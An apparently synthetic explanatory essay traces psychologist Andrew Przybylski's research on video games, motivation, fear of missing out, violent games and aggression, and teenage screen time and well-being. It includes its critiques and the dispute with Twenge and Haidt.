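# Andrew Przybylski: from motivation research at Rochester to the Oxford Internet Institute

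## Training at Rochester and the first studies of why people play video games

Andrew Przybylski is an American psychologist who has been Professor of Human Behaviour and Technology at the Oxford Internet Institute since 2022. He studies how video games, social media and, more recently, AI affect motivation and well-being. Well-being means how people feel and function, and psychologists usually measure it with questionnaires on mood, life satisfaction or mental health. His work comes up in disputes over technology and mental health largely because he and his co-authors have repeatedly found that one can tell little about people's well-being from the hours they spend on a game. In a 2025 interview with the Huo Family Foundation, a charity that funds his research, he said that the quality of people's engagement online matters more than the quantity (*In Conversation With…Andrew Przybylski*).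 His graduate work already had a similar focus, as he studied what players get out of a game.

At the University of Rochester, in New York State, Przybylski studied religion and classics alongside psychology. He also digitised a psychology professor's videotaped lectures so that students who had missed a class could catch up. He told the Huo Family Foundation that, years later, the same professor asked him to help test a theory about life and online behaviour. Przybylski began reading the research on topics such as addiction to MySpace, an early social network, and the appeal of EverQuest, an online role-playing game. He found little evidence about cause and effect, and made it his goal to study the subject to a better standard.

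He earned his doctorate at Rochester too, where Edward Deci and Richard Ryan had developed self-determination theory. He wrote his early papers on games with Ryan and with Scott Rigby, who ran the games consultancy Immersyve.

### The theory, and some terms

According to self-determination theory, people thrive when their lives satisfy three psychological needs. Autonomy is the sense of acting by choice. World of Warcraft, an online fantasy game, offers it by letting players decide where to explore and how to play. Competence is the sense of being effective, which players of Super Mario 64 get from clearing jumps and obstacles that are hard but not too hard. Relatedness is the sense of connection to others, as when players take on a mission together and help each other. Need satisfaction is the degree to which an activity meets these three needs.

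Deci and Ryan tie the needs to intrinsic motivation, which is doing something because the activity itself is rewarding. This motivation should grow when people feel freer or more capable and weaken when they feel controlled or inept. A cash prize can therefore reduce someone's interest in a task if they feel controlled by it. Games are a good test case because most players earn nothing by playing, and many pay to play.

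A few statistical terms recur in Przybylski's research. A correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two things go together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Its square is the variance explained, the share of the differences between people on one measure that the other measure predicts. A correlation of .30 explains 9 per cent of the variance, and one of .10 explains 1 per cent. When an analysis includes several predictors, a standardised coefficient (β) gives the expected change in the outcome, in standard deviations, when one predictor rises by one standard deviation and the others are held constant. None of these figures is enough on its own to show that one thing causes another.

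Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses and the analysis plan before analysing the data, so that researchers cannot fit their hypotheses to the results. In a registered report, a journal also reviews the plan and accepts the paper in principle before anyone knows the results. Digital trace data are records of behaviour logged by a game or platform rather than estimated by users. The early Rochester studies relied almost entirely on questionnaires.

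### The four studies of 2006

Most psychologists who studied games at the time were looking for harm, especially aggression. The best-known accounts of why people play sorted players by what they did or wanted. Richard Bartle, a pioneer of multiplayer games, had divided them into killers, achievers, socialisers and explorers. Nick Yee, who studied online games, had derived three motives from questionnaire data: achievement, social contact and immersion. Rigby objected that such lists mostly describe the games of the day, and that new kinds of game would produce new kinds of player. In *The Motivational Pull of Video Games*, Ryan, Rigby and Przybylski (2006) proposed the three needs as an explanation that should hold for any player and any game.

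To test it, they built a questionnaire, the Player Experience of Need Satisfaction scale (PENS), on which players rate statements from 1 to 7. "I felt very capable and effective" measures competence. "I did things in the game because they interested me" measures autonomy. The scale also covers how intuitive the controls are and how present players feel in the game world. In the three laboratory studies, students also rated their energy, self-esteem and mood before and after playing.

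In the simplest of these, 89 undergraduates played Super Mario 64 for 20 minutes. Those who felt more autonomy (β = .49) and more competence (β = .34) enjoyed it more. The researchers then offered a choice between more Mario and another popular game; 31 students stayed with Mario and 54 switched. Competence predicted staying (β = .41), but autonomy did not (β = −.04). This choice was the only behaviour the researchers observed directly in any of the paper's studies. On average, the students had less energy after playing, and their mood and self-esteem were unchanged. However, mood and self-esteem rose among those who stayed with Mario and fell among the rest.

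Fifty students then played two adventure games for 40 minutes each on separate days. The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time had a 97.8 per cent rating on a site that ranks games, and A Bug's Life had 56.6 per cent. The students also preferred Zelda, rating their enjoyment of it 4.56 out of 7, compared with 3.60 for A Bug's Life. Autonomy (β = .41) and competence (β = .54) accounted for their stronger wish to play Zelda again. The two games' controls seemed equally intuitive, but intuitive controls were associated with motivation only in Zelda. Rigby called controls the "price of admission" because a player has to master them to get at the game, but they do not make a dull game worth playing.

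A third group, of 58 students, tried up to four well-reviewed games: Super Mario 64 again, a fighting game, a space shooter and a racing game. This let Ryan and colleagues compare each student's experiences across games. Students enjoyed a game more when it gave them more autonomy and competence, with a coefficient of .76 for each need. Self-esteem, however, fell on average after all four games. The laboratory results therefore show that people who felt capable while playing felt better afterward than people who did not, but not that playing makes people feel better in general.

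Only the last study included relatedness. It was an online survey of 730 people, 93 per cent of them male, who had played massively multiplayer games, in which many people share one virtual world. They reported playing an average of 19 hours a week. The researchers entered the three needs and Yee's three motives into the same analysis. The table gives the main coefficients, with brackets around those that are not statistically distinguishable from zero.

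| Outcome | Autonomy | Competence | Relatedness | Yee's achievement motive | Variance explained by all predictors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | .49 | .24 | .12 | (−.06) | 45% |
| Mood after play | .36 | .12 | (.03) | −.21 | 21% |
| Months of future play planned | .15 | .14 | .12 | (−.05) | 10% |
| Hours played per week | (−.03) | .09 | .18 | .19 | 11% |

Ryan and colleagues took this as support for the needs over Yee's list. The results support that conclusion for enjoyment and planned play, where none of Yee's motives added anything, but the achievement motive predicted hours played as well as any need did. It was also associated with worse mood, which the researchers attributed to the pressure of competing. Relatedness and Yee's social motive correlated at .66, meaning they share 44 per cent of their variance, so it is hard to separate their contributions in a regression.

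The right-hand column matters more for what came later. The predictors explained nearly half of the variance in enjoyment but only about a tenth in how much people played or planned to play. The strong result for enjoyment may also come partly from the wording, since a player who agrees with "I did things in the game because they interested me" has almost said that the game was enjoyable.

### Violence, compulsion and a general model

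Przybylski next applied the theory to violent games, which many developers and commentators assumed people bought for the violence. In *The Motivating Role of Violence in Video Games*, Przybylski, Ryan and Rigby (2009) tested that assumption with two surveys and four experiments. In one survey, 923 players answered questions about their current favourite game, and raters scored each game's violence from 1 (none, such as Tetris) to 5 (realistic, such as Grand Theft Auto 3). Autonomy (β = .42) and competence (β = .19) predicted enjoyment, but violence did not (β = .01).

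The best-controlled experiment used a modified version of the shooting game Half-Life 2. All 101 students faced the same challenges, but half killed their opponents in a very bloody way, while the other half tagged them with a marker that made them float gently into the air and vanish. The two groups did not differ in enjoyment, need satisfaction or wanting to play again. With about fifty people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest difference, but a survey of 1,548 players also found no added enjoyment from violence. After controlling for autonomy and competence, more violent games were slightly less enjoyable (β = −.10).

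Aggressive people were a partial exception. In the Half-Life experiment, they were keener to play the bloody version again but did not enjoy it more. In a smaller experiment with 39 young men who played regularly, the aggressive players did enjoy the gorier version more, so the distinction Przybylski and colleagues drew between preferring violence and enjoying it is not firm. In experiments published in 2014, Przybylski turned to the separate question of whether games make people aggressive.

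In another 2009 paper, *Having to versus Wanting to Play*, Przybylski, Netta Weinstein, Ryan and Rigby studied compulsive play by surveying 1,324 players, most of them young men. According to a blog summary, ShockMD's *It’s Not The Video Game It’s The Player That’s The Problem*, players whose needs were satisfied in daily life tended to play because they wanted to, and felt energetic afterwards. Players whose needs were poorly satisfied more often felt that they had to play. They played for longer, enjoyed it less and ended up tenser. The researchers concluded that an unhealthy relationship with games may start in the player's life rather than in the game. That is plausible, but a single survey cannot rule out the reverse, that compulsive play harms the rest of a person's life.

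A year later, Przybylski, Rigby and Ryan (2010) made the general argument in *A Motivational Model of Video Game Engagement* that games' potential to satisfy the three needs explains both their appeal and their effects on well-being. They applied the idea to violent content, aggression after play, disordered play and immersion. If they were right, need satisfaction should be reflected in players' behavior as well as in what they say about a game.

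### Later tests of the theory

The model became popular, especially among researchers in human–computer interaction, the field that studies how people use computers. Tyack and Mekler (2024), in *Self-Determination Theory and HCI Games Research*, reviewed 259 papers on games that used self-determination theory. They found that 55 per cent used the theory only to back up a statement, supply background or provide a questionnaire. Only 8 per cent used it to design something or tried to extend it, and only six papers contested it. Researchers whose results did not fit the theory were generally unwilling to fault it.

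Tyack and Mekler trace part of the problem to the Rochester papers. The 2009 paper on violence reported that two rounds of statistical analysis, on data from 2,000 regular players, had validated the PENS scale. As far as Tyack and Mekler know, nobody published that analysis. The scale is also proprietary, and its full list of questions is not openly available. Przybylski's two co-authors, Ryan and Rigby, had founded Immersyve, whose material features the scale prominently, so they had a commercial as well as a scientific interest in it.

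They also question Rigby and Ryan's related need density hypothesis, which holds that games satisfy needs so reliably that people with unsatisfying lives are at risk of playing too much. The 2009 survey on compulsive play is consistent with the claim about risk. But Przybylski and Weinstein later found that people with more satisfying lives also get more need satisfaction from games, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that games substitute for what life lacks.

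Much of this concerns how researchers have handled the theory, and it leaves open whether the theory is right about players. Przybylski's own group has since challenged the theory more directly. *All BANG, little buck*, by Ballou, Földes and colleagues, with Przybylski as last author, compared players' reports of need satisfaction with logs of what they played afterwards. BANG stands for Basic Needs in Games, a recent model that builds on self-determination theory.

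Their main study was preregistered as part of a registered report. It followed 555 American players, aged 18 to 40, who shared their records from Xbox, Nintendo Switch or the PC games platform Steam and answered short daily surveys for 30 days. The surveys supported the theory's account of experience. On days when a game satisfied a player's needs by one point more than usual on a 7-point scale, the player's need satisfaction in life as a whole was 0.24 points higher.

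The logs, however, showed almost no relation between need satisfaction in a game and whether the person played in the following 24 hours. Each extra point of satisfaction was associated with a 0.04 increase in the log-odds of playing (95 per cent confidence interval −0.03 to 0.12). Players played after 51.6 per cent of the surveys, so this amounts to a difference of roughly one percentage point in the chance of playing. The model also implies that people whose needs are frustrated in daily life will turn to games to compensate. The coefficient for that was −0.08 (−0.16 to 0.00), which if anything suggests the opposite. Ballou and colleagues found similar results when they tried windows of 6 and 12 hours, measured minutes played instead of whether someone played, and tested each need separately.

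They then turned to an existing dataset from PowerWash Simulator, a game about cleaning with a pressure washer. It covers 101,602 sessions by 8,969 players, who answered prompts in the game about every ten minutes. The prompts covered autonomy and competence but not relatedness. For a player who moved from the bottom of a 10-point scale to the top, the model predicted a session 5.9 minutes longer, though the confidence interval included no difference. It also predicted that the next session would begin 3.7 hours sooner. Players almost never moved that far. Their need satisfaction typically varied by 0.71 points between sessions, which corresponds to a wait only about 3 per cent shorter before the next session. This analysis was exploratory, but it fits an earlier study that Przybylski co-wrote, in which need satisfaction and logged play over two weeks correlated at .07, so they shared half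 of one per cent of their variance.

Ballou and colleagues offer several possible reasons, though the data do not show which is correct. People may play out of habit, at the same hour or in response to the same cue, however the last session went. Past rewards may keep them coming back without any conscious sense of autonomy or competence. Or a satisfying session may leave them sated for a while, which self-determination theory rules out for psychological needs.

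The new results weaken the 2006 paper's link between needs and actual play, but not its link between needs and enjoyment, which Ballou and colleagues do not dispute. The evidence for the link to play was always weaker. Needs accounted for a tenth of the variance in the hours and plans that players reported, and the only other evidence was one choice made by 85 students in a laboratory. Players' estimates are also a weak guide to what they do. In the new study, reported weekly play and logged play correlated at only .28, though this is partly because a weekly estimate was compared with single days.

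However, the old and new studies tested somewhat different things. The students in 2006 compared one game with another. The new study tested whether its 555 players, who already reported playing about 18 hours a week, would play anything at all in the next day. Needs could still influence which game people pick, or whether they are still playing it months later, and neither of the new datasets tests that. The logs also leave out PlayStation and many of the games people play on the Switch. Ballou and colleagues want a few targeted studies under the conditions most likely to reveal the effect. If it still doesn't appear, they write, the model's claims about behaviour should be revised or removed.

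## Essex and the first years at Oxford: fear of missing out, aggression and moderate screen use

Przybylski spent three years as a Research Lecturer at the University of Essex before moving to Oxford in 2013, the Huo Family Foundation reports. He became a Research Fellow at the Oxford Internet Institute in September 2013, a Senior Research Fellow in December 2016 and an Associate Professor in July 2017, according to his staff page there, *Professor Andrew Przybylski*. The University of Oxford's job advert *Postdoctoral Researcher* (2024) describes the institute, which dates from 2001, as a department for research and teaching on the social science of the internet. Its staff study subjects ranging from online politics to working conditions in the gig economy.

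His main co-author in this period was the psychologist Netta Weinstein, who had already worked with him on the 2009 survey of compulsive play. In *The Ideal Self at Play* (2012), Przybylski, Weinstein, Murayama, Lynch and Ryan proposed that people like games partly because they can try out traits they would like to have but seldom express. Players found games most motivating, and their emotions changed most, when they felt during play like the person they wanted to be. According to a summary by the Association for Psychological Science, the journal's publisher, people with a wider gap between their actual and ideal selves were also keener to play.

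### Fear of missing out

While Przybylski was at Essex, journalists and marketers were already writing about the fear of missing out, or FoMO. In one industry poll, nearly three-quarters of young adults said they experienced it. In *Motivational, emotional, and behavioral correlates of fear of missing out*, Przybylski, Murayama and colleagues (2013) built the first research scale for it. They defined FoMO as a pervasive worry that other people might be having rewarding experiences without you, along with a wish to keep up constantly with what they are doing.

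They began with 32 statements based on popular and industry writing and gave them to 1,013 adults, mostly in the United States and India, who rated how true each statement was of them from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). They recruited the participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and paid them $0.30 each. The researchers dropped seven statements that fitted poorly with the rest. They then used item response theory, which estimates how precisely a question measures people at each level of a trait, to pick the ten that worked best across the range from low to high FoMO. One of the ten is "I get anxious when I don't know what my friends are up to." A person's score is the average of the ten ratings.

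The second sample was nationally representative, with 2,079 British adults aged 22 to 65 who took part in September 2011. FoMO was lower in older people (*r* = −.37), and among younger participants men scored slightly higher than women.

Przybylski and colleagues used self-determination theory to explain who feels fear of missing out (FoMO). They expected it to be stronger in people whose daily lives did little to satisfy the theory's three needs, and they expected it to draw people to social media. People with lower need satisfaction did report more FoMO (r = −.29, or about 8 per cent shared variance). People with more FoMO also reported worse moods and less satisfaction with life. They used social media at mealtimes, just after waking and just before sleep on more days (β = .40).

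Need satisfaction was only weakly related to social media use (β = −.12), and the relation disappeared once the researchers added FoMO to the analysis. They concluded that FoMO explained the link. The results fit that explanation, but they would look much the same if heavy social media use came first and showed people more of what they were missing. The FoMO scale also overlaps a little with social media use, since one of its ten statements is about the importance of sharing good times online. Przybylski and colleagues acknowledged that their surveys measured people at only one point in time and that only experiments could test cause and effect.

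The third sample, 87 first-year university students, was much smaller. Students with more FoMO used Facebook more and had more positive feelings while using it (β = .31), but also more negative ones (β = .40). They were somewhat more likely to open it during lectures (β = .27). Among the 62 students who drove regularly, those with more FoMO were more likely to look at their phones while driving (β = .28).

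### Frustration and violent content

After studying whether violence makes games more appealing in the 2009 paper, Przybylski worked with Deci, Rigby and Ryan to study whether it makes players aggressive. The leading theory, the general aggression model, holds that repeated exposure to violent media brings aggressive thoughts to mind more readily and so makes aggressive behaviour more likely. Self-determination theory offers another explanation, that people become aggressive when something thwarts their basic needs. A game with baffling controls can thwart the need for competence even if the game isn't violent. Przybylski and his colleagues tested this explanation in seven studies, published in 2014 as *Competence-Impeding Electronic Games and Players’ Aggressive Feelings, Thoughts, and Behaviors*.

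They first reworked a well-known experiment that had compared a violent game with a peaceful one. Players steer a paper plane with two keys in the peaceful game, Glider Pro 4, and fight using a mouse and 20 keys in the violent one, Marathon 2. Among 99 students, those who felt less in command of the controls came to feel more aggressive (β = −.33), whichever game they played. The two games did not differ in their overall effect on aggressive feelings. But students found the violent game's controls harder, so researchers who compare games like these may be varying difficulty when they mean to vary violence.

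To separate the two, the researchers altered the games. They gave 101 students either a bloody or a bloodless version of Half-Life 2, like those in the 2009 work. Aggressive feelings again depended on mastery of the controls (β = −.22), not the blood. In two experiments with Tetris, which has no violence, they gave some students a simple button layout and others an awkward one. The awkward layout made students quicker to recognise aggressive words relative to neutral ones (β = .23), and in the second experiment it raised their aggressive feelings (*r* = .34). In a further experiment with Half-Life 2, students who had practised for ten minutes felt less aggressive afterwards than those who had not (β = −.20).

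Only one of the seven studies measured aggressive behaviour. Forty-seven students each held a hand in water at 4°C for 25 seconds, believing that the previous participant had chosen the time. They then played Tetris for ten minutes. Some had the normal game, which deals pieces at random. The others had a version that calculated how useful each possible piece would be and, in three rounds out of four, dealt the worst one. Afterwards, the students said how long the next participant should keep a hand in the water. They chose 22 seconds on average after the normal game and 30 after the rigged one.

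The last study was a survey of 308 regular players, who each described three games they had recently played. They reported less aggressive feeling after games that made them feel competent, and the games' violence ratings made no difference.

The evidence that frustration causes aggression is fairly good, because three different ways of making a game harder all had the expected effect. But it covers only the first few minutes after play, and the behavioural result comes from 47 people. Suggesting that a stranger keep a hand in cold water for a few more seconds is also much milder than fighting. Przybylski and colleagues wrote that researchers still needed to check laboratory measures like this against real-world aggression.

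The evidence on violent content is harder to judge, because an experiment with about a hundred people has only an even chance of detecting a correlation of .20. Still, the three experiments that compared more and less violent games all produced estimates close to zero (between −.08 and .03).

### Preregistration and the 2019 study of teenagers

Psychology was by then in a replication crisis. Many published findings had failed to reappear when other researchers repeated the studies. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn had described one cause in *False-Positive Psychology* (2011): researchers can make almost anything look statistically significant if they can choose their analysis after seeing the data and don't have to disclose it. Przybylski and Weinstein cited that paper when they recommended preregistration in *A Large-Scale Test of the Goldilocks Hypothesis* (2017). They had preregistered their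 own analysis and made their data and materials public.

This became his normal way of working. A publication list, *Andrew Przybylski*, includes three other 2019 papers he co-wrote with Weinstein that have "preregistered" in their titles. They cover cyberbullying, dysregulated gaming, and whether the way adults present limits on technology affects what teenagers hide from them. His University of Oxford profile page, *Showing articles associated with Andrew Przybylski*, lists "open, robust, and reproducible science" among his interests.

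Research on violent games gave him plenty of reasons to change. In *Violent video game engagement is not associated with adolescents' aggressive behaviour*, Przybylski and Weinstein (2019) pointed out that the most popular laboratory measure of aggression, the competitive reaction time task, had been used in more than 125 papers and scored in more than 155 ways. Three papers based on one Singaporean survey had each calculated violent play differently from the same questions. In the 2014 paper, Przybylski had himself measured aggressive feelings with a 35-item scale in some studies and a six-item scale in others.

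The 2019 paper was the first registered report on violent games and aggression. Przybylski and Weinstein surveyed 1,004 British 14- and 15-year-olds and the same number of carers in March 2018. The teenagers named up to three games they had played most in the past month and estimated how long they played each on a typical day. A coder who did not know the purpose of the study checked whether each game carried the violence label of PEGI, the European ratings system, and nearly two-thirds did. The carers rated five statements about the teenager's conduct, such as "Often fights with other children or bullies them," so no teenager judged both the violence of a game and their own behaviour.

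Przybylski and Weinstein also decided beforehand what would count as a meaningful result. Hilgard and colleagues had reanalysed 37 earlier studies and found a correlation of .21 between playing violent games and self-reported aggression. A sample of 443 would have given a 99 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of .20, and Przybylski and Weinstein's sample was more than twice that size.

They found a correlation of .01, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −.08 to .10. They also found no sign of a curve, so they could not identify an amount of play beyond which aggression rose. The result was similar when they gave more weight to games with higher age ratings, and when they used American ratings instead.

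The figure of .01 is adjusted for gender and for the teenagers' own ratings of how aggressive, angry and hostile they generally are. Adjusting for those ratings may have hidden some of any effect, because if violent games make someone more aggressive in general, the ratings would rise too. But the correlation before any adjustment was only .08, which explains less than 1 per cent of the variance and is still well below .21.

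In an analysis outside their registered plan, Przybylski and Weinstein found that carers reported more aggressive behaviour in teenagers who agreed that they spent a lot of time playing video games (*r* = .25). They wrote that they might have built the paper around this correlation if they had not committed to an analysis in advance.

The researchers concluded that violent play has no measurable effect on teenagers' real-life aggression, which is a stronger claim than a single survey can support. The study covered one month, so it could have missed effects that build up over years, and the teenagers still estimated their own playing time. The researchers accepted that some groups of young people might respond differently from the average, and that competition, trash talk or feelings of incompetence during play could make people angry.

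### The Goldilocks hypothesis

The 2017 paper was about screen time in general, which the American Academy of Pediatrics had recommended limiting for children. Przybylski and Weinstein suggested that moderate use is harmless and may even help, because teenagers with too little access miss out on information and activities they could share with their friends. Only heavy use would crowd out other things. They named the idea after Goldilocks, the fairy-tale girl who likes her porridge neither too hot nor too cold. Most researchers had instead assumed the displacement hypothesis, which holds that every hour on a screen takes time away from something better, such as friends, books or exercise, so harm grows steadily with use.

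They tested it on survey answers from 120,115 English 15-year-olds. The teenagers averaged 47.5 on a 14-item well-being questionnaire scored from 14 to 70. They also reported how long they spent on weekdays and at weekends watching films and television, playing games, using computers, and using smartphones.

For each activity, the researchers fitted the quadratic curve well-being = *a* + *bh* + *ch*², where *h* is hours per day. If *c* is negative, the curve peaks at *h* = −*b*/(2*c*). For watching at weekends, *b* was 1.65 and *c* was −0.17, which puts the peak at about 4 hours 50 minutes. They then fitted separate straight lines below and above each peak to check that well-being changed direction or began to fall there. The table gives the turning points after controls for gender, ethnicity and how deprived the teenager's area was, along with the change in well-being for each further hour.

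| Activity | Weekday turning point | Points per hour beyond it | Weekend turning point | Points per hour beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films and television | 3 h 41 min | −0.90 | 4 h 50 min | −1.09 |
| Video games | 1 h 40 min | −0.60 | 3 h 35 min | −0.63 |
| Computers | 4 h 17 min | −0.89 | 4 h 39 min | −0.93 |
| Smartphones | 1 h 57 min | −0.53 | 4 h 10 min | −0.83 |

Below the turning points, well-being stayed level or rose with use, except that it fell by 0.10 points per hour of smartphone use at weekends. It rose most with smartphone use on weekdays, by 0.80 points per hour.

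The declines in well-being beyond the turning points were small. A teenager who played games for three hours beyond the weekday turning point would be expected to score 1.8 points lower, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. Use beyond the turning points explained 1 per cent or less of the variance in well-being. Eating breakfast regularly and sleeping regularly were each associated with well-being about three times as strongly.

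These results count against the idea that each extra hour does equal harm. They are less useful as a guide to how many hours to allow, because Przybylski and Weinstein gave no margins of error for the turning points and some of the curves barely peak. For weekday gaming, for example, well-being was flat up to 1 hour 40 minutes and then began to dip.

The linear coefficient *b* for weekday games was 3.56 before the controls and 0.21 after them. Much of the apparent benefit of playing a little therefore reflected differences between groups of teenagers, probably including the fact that boys play far more than girls. The survey measured only a few such differences, and others could explain some of the remaining association. Teenagers who never use a smartphone, for example, may be unusual in ways that affect their well-being.

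The researchers also disclosed three departures from their preregistered plan. They lacked data on two planned background variables, whether the parents were married and whether the teenager was born in the UK. They settled on models with both a linear and a quadratic term after plotting the data and seeing no steady decline. And they dropped an analysis of total screen time because about 20 per cent of the teenagers reported more than 12 hours on a weekday, presumably by counting two screens at once. The second change matters most because they had seen the shape of the data before they chose the final models. It probably did not create the pattern, though, since the sample was so large and most activities showed a similar curve.

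A single survey cannot show that screens caused any of this. Unhappy teenagers may spend longer on their phones, or trouble at home may lead to both unhappiness and more time online. Przybylski and Weinstein sometimes call the declines harmful effects, which is a stronger claim than the data support. The hours were also self-reported, and they suspected that some teenagers had exaggerated for fun, which could make the link between heavy use and low well-being look stronger than it is. They wanted later studies to add reports from carers, friends and teachers. By 2019 they were also asking for games companies' play records, and for researchers to link these to long-running household surveys.

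## Director of research: large surveys with Amy Orben, game records with Matti Vuorre

Przybylski was Director of Research from March 2018 to April 2022, according to the Oxford Internet Institute. In those years he also began a programme on adolescent well-being, funded by the Huo Family Foundation. Its researchers examine the common assumptions that young people's mental well-being is falling sharply and that digital technology may be the cause. In the Huo Family Foundation's *In conversation with…Professor Andrew Przybylski* (2020), he pointed out that a child who is online for three hours could be scrolling through Instagram or learning to play an instrument. The surveys he had to work with mostly recorded hours of use, which teenagers reported from memory.

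He had two main collaborators. Amy Orben, then a doctoral student at Oxford and now a group leader at Cambridge, worked with him on large national surveys. Matti Vuorre, then a researcher at the institute and now at Tilburg University in the Netherlands, worked with him on play records from games companies.

### Six hundred million ways to analyse a survey

In 2017 the psychologist Jean Twenge and colleagues linked screen time to depressive symptoms in two large surveys of American teenagers. Orben criticised the paper in a blog post, then set out with Przybylski to learn how much such findings depend on the researcher's choices. They published their paper in January 2019. In *Improving Transparency*, Orben presents the study as a chapter of her doctoral thesis.

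They used the same two American surveys, Monitoring the Future and the Youth Risk Behavior Survey, and added the Millennium Cohort Study, which follows British children born around the end of 2000. The three surveys cover 355,358 teenagers, most of them aged 12 to 18, who responded between 2007 and 2016.

The Youth Risk Behavior Survey has five questions about sadness and suicide, and a researcher could use any one or any combination of them, which gives 2⁵ − 1 = 31 options. There are two reasonable ways to score the answers and three ways to measure technology use (electronic devices, television or the average of both). The researcher can also adjust for background variables or leave them out. That makes 31 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 372 defensible analyses of one simple question. The same reasoning gives 603,979,752 analyses for the British study, which has 24 questions for teenagers and 25 for their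 carers.

Preregistration is little help here because the data are already available and researchers can't prove they haven't looked at them. Orben and Przybylski instead used specification curve analysis, a method from Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, who had written *False-Positive Psychology*. The researcher runs every defensible version of the analysis and orders the results from most negative to most positive. For the British data, Orben and Przybylski ran 20,004 versions, including the ones earlier researchers had used and a random selection of the rest.

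| Survey | Teenagers | Defensible analyses | Median β, all technology use | Median variance explained | Median β, narrower measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youth Risk Behavior Survey | 74,814 | 372 | −.035 | 0.1% | −.071 (electronic devices) |
| Monitoring the Future | 268,672 | 40,966 | −.005 | under 0.1% | −.031 (social media) |
| Millennium Cohort Study | 11,872 | 603,979,752 | −.032 | 0.4% | −.056 (social media) |

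The link was unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers built 500 artificial versions of each dataset in which technology use and well-being were unrelated, and none produced a median as large as the real one. Most of the analyses that Twenge and colleagues had chosen for Monitoring the Future in 2017 were towards the negative end of the range. Their social media analysis was at the 12th percentile and their television analyses were at the 15th and 16th, but their analysis of getting news online was near the middle, at the 55th.

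The main result was that technology use explains at most 0.4 per cent of the variance in well-being. The square root of 0.004 is about 0.06, so a teenager whose use is one standard deviation above average would be expected to score about 0.06 standard deviations below average on well-being. That is roughly the 47th percentile, compared with the 50th for a teenager in the middle.

"At most" could mislead, though, because the figure is the highest of the three medians, and half of the British analyses gave a larger one. For social media alone, the British median was 0.9 per cent. The "at most" figure is also larger than the square of the median coefficient, −.032, because positive and negative coefficients cancel out in a median, but squaring makes them all positive.

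To give a sense of scale, the researchers compared technology use with other things in the same surveys. In the Youth Risk Behavior Survey, being bullied had a negative association with well-being 4.3 times as strong as that of technology use, and smoking marijuana had one 2.7 times as strong. The association for eating potatoes was 0.9 times as strong. In the British data, the association for wearing glasses was 1.5 times as strong. Przybylski used the potato and glasses comparisons to explain the result to parents and policymakers in the Oxford Internet Institute's press release *Technology use explains at most 0.4% of adolescent wellbeing* (2019).

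In the British data, the coefficient for technology use (−.042) was almost identical to those for binge drinking (−.043) and being arrested (−.041). Few people would conclude from this that binge drinking is safe for 14-year-olds. A small correlation in a survey like this is weak evidence of either harm or safety. The published paper called the effects "too small to warrant policy change", but in her thesis Orben wrote that they were "probably" too small.

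An outside expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, a British press office for science, said the study could not separate daytime schoolwork from scrolling at ten at night. Przybylski has made the same point about measuring screen use in hours.

### The dispute with Twenge and Haidt

Twenge, Haidt and colleagues objected to the study in *Underestimating digital media harm* (2020), published in the same journal. Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, argues that social media is a major cause of rising mental illness among teenage girls. One objection, also reported in the Psychology of Technology Institute's *Teens and Tech*, was that the study pooled social media with other kinds of screen use.

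In 2022 Twenge, Haidt and two colleagues tested how much such choices mattered by running their own specification curve analysis on the same surveys. After reproducing the original results, they looked at each activity separately, split girls from boys, gave the well-being scales equal weight and removed control variables that might be consequences of technology use. Among girls, the median coefficients for social media were now between −.11 and −.24. Squaring these coefficients gives 1.2 to 5.8 per cent of the variance, or 3 to 14 times the headline figure.

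Separating social media from television is clearly right if the question is about social media. But it explains only part of the gap, since Orben and Przybylski's own medians for social media, across both sexes, were −.031 and −.056. Splitting by sex is also reasonable, and they later did it themselves.

The choice of control variables is harder to settle. In the British data, the median coefficient was −.068 without controls and −.005 with them, so nearly the whole association depends on this choice. The controls include how close teenagers are to their parents and how they feel about school. Adjusting for closeness hides some of the harm if social media makes teenagers unhappy by pulling them away from their parents. But if teenagers who are less close to their parents are both unhappier and more often online, failing to adjust exaggerates the harm. Researchers can't distinguish between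 these possibilities using a survey taken at one point in time.

The median association was −.046 when teenagers rated their own well-being and almost exactly zero when their carers rated it. Orben suspected that the association partly reflects one person answering both sets of questions. That is possible, but the difference may also arise because carers miss much of what teenagers feel.

Twenge and Haidt's other main objection was to judging the importance of social media use by how much variance it explains. Haidt, in *Why Some Researchers Think I’m Wrong About Social Media and Mental Illness*, points out that girls who spend over four hours a day on social media have two to three times the depression rate of light users. Such a gap can exist even when use explains little of the variance in well-being. Suppose well-being follows a bell curve, the lowest-scoring tenth of girls count as depressed,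 and well-being and social media use correlate at −.20, so that use explains 4 per cent of the variance. About 16 per cent of girls whose use is 1.5 standard deviations above average would then be depressed, compared with 5 per cent of girls whose use is equally far below average. With a correlation of −.06, the rates would be about 12 and 8 per cent.

Orben and Przybylski published a reply in 2020, with new analyses of Monitoring the Future and the British data. They cited the statisticians Altman and Royston on the problems with splitting a continuous measure into groups, such as heavy and light users. Splitting loses information and gives researchers one more choice to make after seeing the data, which is a good reason not to test for an association this way. Even so, a modest correlation can go with a large difference in risk between the extremes, though a tripled rate of depression doesn't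 show that social media caused it.

Twenge, Haidt and colleagues also complained that straight-line correlations miss curved relationships, like the ones Przybylski had reported in 2017. Orben accepts in her thesis that the true relationship is probably not a straight line.

Haidt also argues that social media changes life for a whole generation, including teenagers who don't use it. A girl who quits Instagram alone may become isolated, even if all girls would be better off quitting together. Comparing users with non-users would then understate the harm. This could be true, but these surveys cannot test it. Haidt and Rausch (2026), in *Social media is harming adolescents*, a chapter of the World Happiness Report, maintain that the harm is large enough to change the mental health of whole populations.

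### Ages of greater sensitivity

*Windows of developmental sensitivity to social media* (Orben, Przybylski and colleagues, 2022) later gave the critics some support. The researchers used two British surveys of 84,011 people aged 10 to 80 to test whether the link between social media use and life satisfaction changes with age. The association was most negative in adolescence, and between the ages of 12 and 15 it differed clearly between the sexes. Among people aged 16 to 21, those who used social media very little or very much were less satisfied than those in between, as the Goldilocks hypothesis predicts. This pattern was absent among those aged 10 to 15. In that group, light users were no less satisfied than moderate ones, and girls who used social media heavily were much less satisfied than boys who did.

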